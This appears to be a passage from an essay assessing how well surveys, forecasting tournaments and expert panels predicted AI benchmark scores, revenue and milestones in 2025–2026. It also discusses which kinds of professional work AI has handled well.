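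| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

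On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have. (The OSWorld figure may refer to an earlier result of 66.3%.) By contrast, the 2021 crowd's 90% interval for MATH missed the result by a wide margin.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, and these errors partly cancelled out. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it comes from testing Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

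On Cybench, whose tasks come from professional security contests, the forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents based their forecasts on the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in past scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were good at cyberattacks.

The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. Respondents argued that reasoning models suited its tasks, that companies were optimising for it, and that scores usually rise quickly through the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI considered these arguments sound and could not fully explain why the score fell short of the forecast. Faulty questions probably did not cap the score at 81%, because in Epoch AI's own runs, different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

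The respondents expected the odds of success to rise about threefold on both tests from the post-o3 starting points. The odds actually rose 8.5-fold on Cybench and only 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents judged the general pace well but did not foresee which test would improve faster.

Respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given $21.8 billion, so the old figure explains about 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8 times in one year. Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with the year's total, but few of the written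 explanations suggest this.

The respondents expected public concern about technology to grow much more than it did. Those with the highest forecasts thought job losses and safety worries would attract attention. The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models' risks. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because they underestimated how much models could help people without expert training, and OpenAI raised that rating too.

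### Who answered, and why timelines mattered little

AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through X and its newsletter. Of the 421, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their good benchmark forecasts therefore come from young enthusiasts who follow AI closely, and may be weak evidence of how well other experts would have done.

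People who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the benchmark results slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The group with short timelines forecast higher scores, which made them more accurate on Cybench, where progress was fast, and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it was slow. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the same pattern among three of its staff, who finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They did especially well on Cybench and worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high.

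Respondents who expected human-level AI later forecast the benchmarks as well as those who expected it sooner, so accurate benchmark forecasts give no reason to prefer the earlier date. The AI Futures Project also remarks that it would be naive to conclude from the respondents' roughly accurate benchmark forecasts that human-level AI is on track for 2030, their median date.

### Forecasts for 2026

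AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much faster people work with AI). The survey closed on 25 January, and final results won't be available until the end of the year. One of its questions also became a play-money market on Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which showed a 70% chance that time horizons would double in less than four and a half months.

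Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, published separate forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For 2025, Cotra had underestimated revenue and overestimated scores on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. For the end of 2026, Cotra forecast a score of 169 on Epoch AI's general capability index, up from 154. That extended the recent trend of 15.5 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 was close to that trend.

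Cotra had also listed ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of 2026, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported that AI was well ahead of the forecast in mathematics. It had solved the hardest IMO problem, one of the likely tasks. It had also arguably done the mathematics for a paper in a top journal, one of the unlikely ones, though perhaps not well enough to write the paper alone. Planning a child's birthday party was another likely task, but Cotra found no clear example of an agent doing it from start to finish.

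### The Metaculus tournament

Before 2025, forecasters tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate other signs of progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI on Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias, but forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing hardware and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though this could be chance.

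The hardware and publication questions are weak evidence about AI's usefulness. Some were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. The economic questions are more relevant. Forecasts on these had been slightly too optimistic, but respondents to the 2025 survey greatly underestimated revenue growth. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that practical effects will always fall short of expectations while benchmark results exceed them.

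About 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat a guess that spread probability evenly over the possible answers. The average score was well below Metaculus's usual level, even though the tournament offered prizes. A smaller set of Metaculus questions from 2019 and 2020, answered by top forecasters and AI safety experts, had better scores and no sign of bias. In the later tournament, questions with more participants did not have better scores, although every question had at least 25.

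### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel that regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions. Its early forecasts for mathematics were too cautious. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, about a year after that paper appeared.

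The panel's programming forecast failed even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score was five problems out of 15, which is compatible with a true success rate from 15% to 58%, and earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast was still wrong, but five years of expected progress did not happen in a few weeks.

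The panel's latest capability forecasts come from April and May 2026. The median expert predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

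The experts also gave 2030 as the median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability, which does not fit their forecast for 2026. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, which means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. Some panellists may have expected a slowdown, and the two medians may reflect different people's answers. Still, the superforecasters' date of 2028 was closer to the trend both groups expected for 2026.

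For expert-level work in general, the experts forecast when most panellists would agree that an AI could outperform 90% of professionals on almost all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of happening by 2050. Multiplying these medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050.

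A forecast about what the panel will agree on also differs slightly from a forecast about AI. The institute revised its *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that it had presented answers to similar questions as plain probabilities.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts and the superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-level scale of how much technologies change society, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. These revisions are small, given that AI reached several milestones early during those nine months.

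### Judgement and trend lines

The table compares forecasts by how far they missed in odds. The S-curve forecasts are the ones from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

| Forecast | Lead time | Predicted | Result | Predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 contest, MATH | 9 months | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 times too low |
| 2022 tournament's AI experts, MATH | 2 years | 80% | 94.8% | 4.6 times too low |
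| AI Digest survey, Cybench | 1 year | 62% | 82% | 2.8 times too low |
| S-curve, Cybench | 1 year | 66% | 82% | 2.3 times too low |
| AI Digest survey, SWE-bench Verified | 1 year | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7 times too high |
| S-curve, SWE-bench Verified | 1 year | 87% | 80.9% | 1.6 times too high |
| Expert panel, LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | 1 year | 14% | 33% or more | At least 3 times too low |

In forecasts made a year ahead, neither the S-curves nor the survey was clearly more accurate, except on RE-Bench, where the survey was much closer. The two methods are hard to separate because many respondents were extending trends themselves.

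Experts' forecasts many years ahead have the worst record. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

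Some long-range forecasts did much better. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI's development. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that most of the forecast's technical predictions held up, including chatbots, models that reason in written notes, and agents, while most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Nardo attributes the success to a willingness to take trend lines seriously even when they pointed to outcomes that sounded like science fiction. But people remember this forecast because it succeeded, so it shows that such accuracy was possible in 2021, not that the method usually works.

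*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on its numerical predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The February figure depends on how they average, and counting each prediction separately instead of each category would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

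A forecaster who extends a trend line also has to judge what level the trend must reach. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

The project's later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives more weight to uplift, because it is easier to say how much AI would have to speed up coding than how long a horizon it would need. Uplift is closer to professional work than a benchmark is, but it is harder to measure, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI.

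### Did forecasters learn?

A shorter lead time cannot explain the improvement from the 2021 contest to the 2025 survey, because the worst forecast in the table had the shortest lead time. Prieto also found that forecasts were no less accurate on questions that took about two years to resolve than on those that resolved within a year. That finding does not cover forecasts made decades ahead, such as the one for 2054.

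Todd seems to have learned from two errors he identifies in his 2025 forecasts. He had set his numbers halfway between the old rate of progress and the faster one that began in 2024, and he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both errors. In August 2025 he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September. Epoch AI's corrections to the answer key explain some of the difference, but the best score on the old version had already passed 32% a year early.

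AI researchers as a group show no such improvement. In October 2023 they expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in 2050, and fourteen months later they expected it in about 2054. The two surveys may have calculated their dates differently, so the delay may not be real, but there is no sign that a year of rapid progress led researchers to expect a solution sooner.

The good benchmark forecasts differ from the bad ones mostly in how much the forecasters knew about the test. In 2021 they had only a few MATH scores, all below 7%. The expert panel of late 2025 had a similar problem with LiveCodeBench Pro, on which the leading models had each solved one hard problem out of 15, and it did badly even though the lessons of MATH were available. By contrast, the AI Digest respondents had higher starting scores on most of their benchmarks, and two-thirds of them answered after o3 had shown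 what was possible on FrontierMath.

### Why contest success carried over in some cases

Accurate forecasts of scores have limited use if nobody knows which scores correspond to expert-level work. One common explanation for AI's successes is that it does well wherever a computer can check the result, because developers can then train a model on millions of marked attempts. Another is that it does well when somebody else has found and stated the problem. The cases in the table test both explanations on work outside student contests.

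| Work | Can a computer score it? | Does the task state everything that counts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving statements for First Proof, October 2026 | No | Yes | ProofCouncil solved 9 of 10 |
| Speeding up a web service at ISUCON 2026 | Yes | No | An agent working alone won |
| Repairing open-source software | In part | No | Maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that passed the tests |
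| Designing AI evaluations for METR | No | No | METR's staff found none useful |
| Planning a wedding for 100 guests | No | No | Still far off in August 2026 |

Automatic checking cannot be the whole explanation, because First Proof needed 30 human referees. It is plausible that models learned to meet the strict standard of correctness for proofs partly by training on problems a computer could mark. But that would weaken the explanation, because if such training also helps with work a computer can't mark, a forecaster cannot rule out progress on a task just because no computer can score it.

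An agent can also win without a complete statement of the problem. The winning agent at ISUCON had to work out for itself what was slowing the service, but it could test each change by running the scoring program.

In these examples, AI succeeded when it had either a full statement of the task or an automatic score, and did badly when it had neither. Software repair falls in between, since tests check only part of what maintainers require, much of which is unwritten. This would explain why AI moved so quickly from contest mathematics to research, where a theorem to prove is stated as fully as at the IMO.

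The rule is based on only five examples, all chosen after the results were known, and the failures also involved other difficulties. Planning a wedding takes months and depends on caterers, guests and other people who may change their minds. Cotra attributes the failure there to poor reliability and judgement, and notes that the forecast tasks were easy to specify, which favours AI. The rule also leaves out how capable a model has to be. Humanize, built on Kimi K3, had the same fully stated First Proof problems as ProofCouncil and solved none.

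Specialised training can explain differences between models but not the difference between mathematics and software, because OpenAI's general models did well in contests of both kinds. Nomos 1 and Nano-CC owed most of their contest scores to specialised training, so those scores probably overstate what the models can do on other tasks.

A simple, direct test of the effect of specialisation would be to have maintainers review repairs by Nvidia's Ultra-CC and by the general model behind it, without knowing which model wrote each one. The difference in their reviews would show how much of the gain from contest training carries over to professional work.
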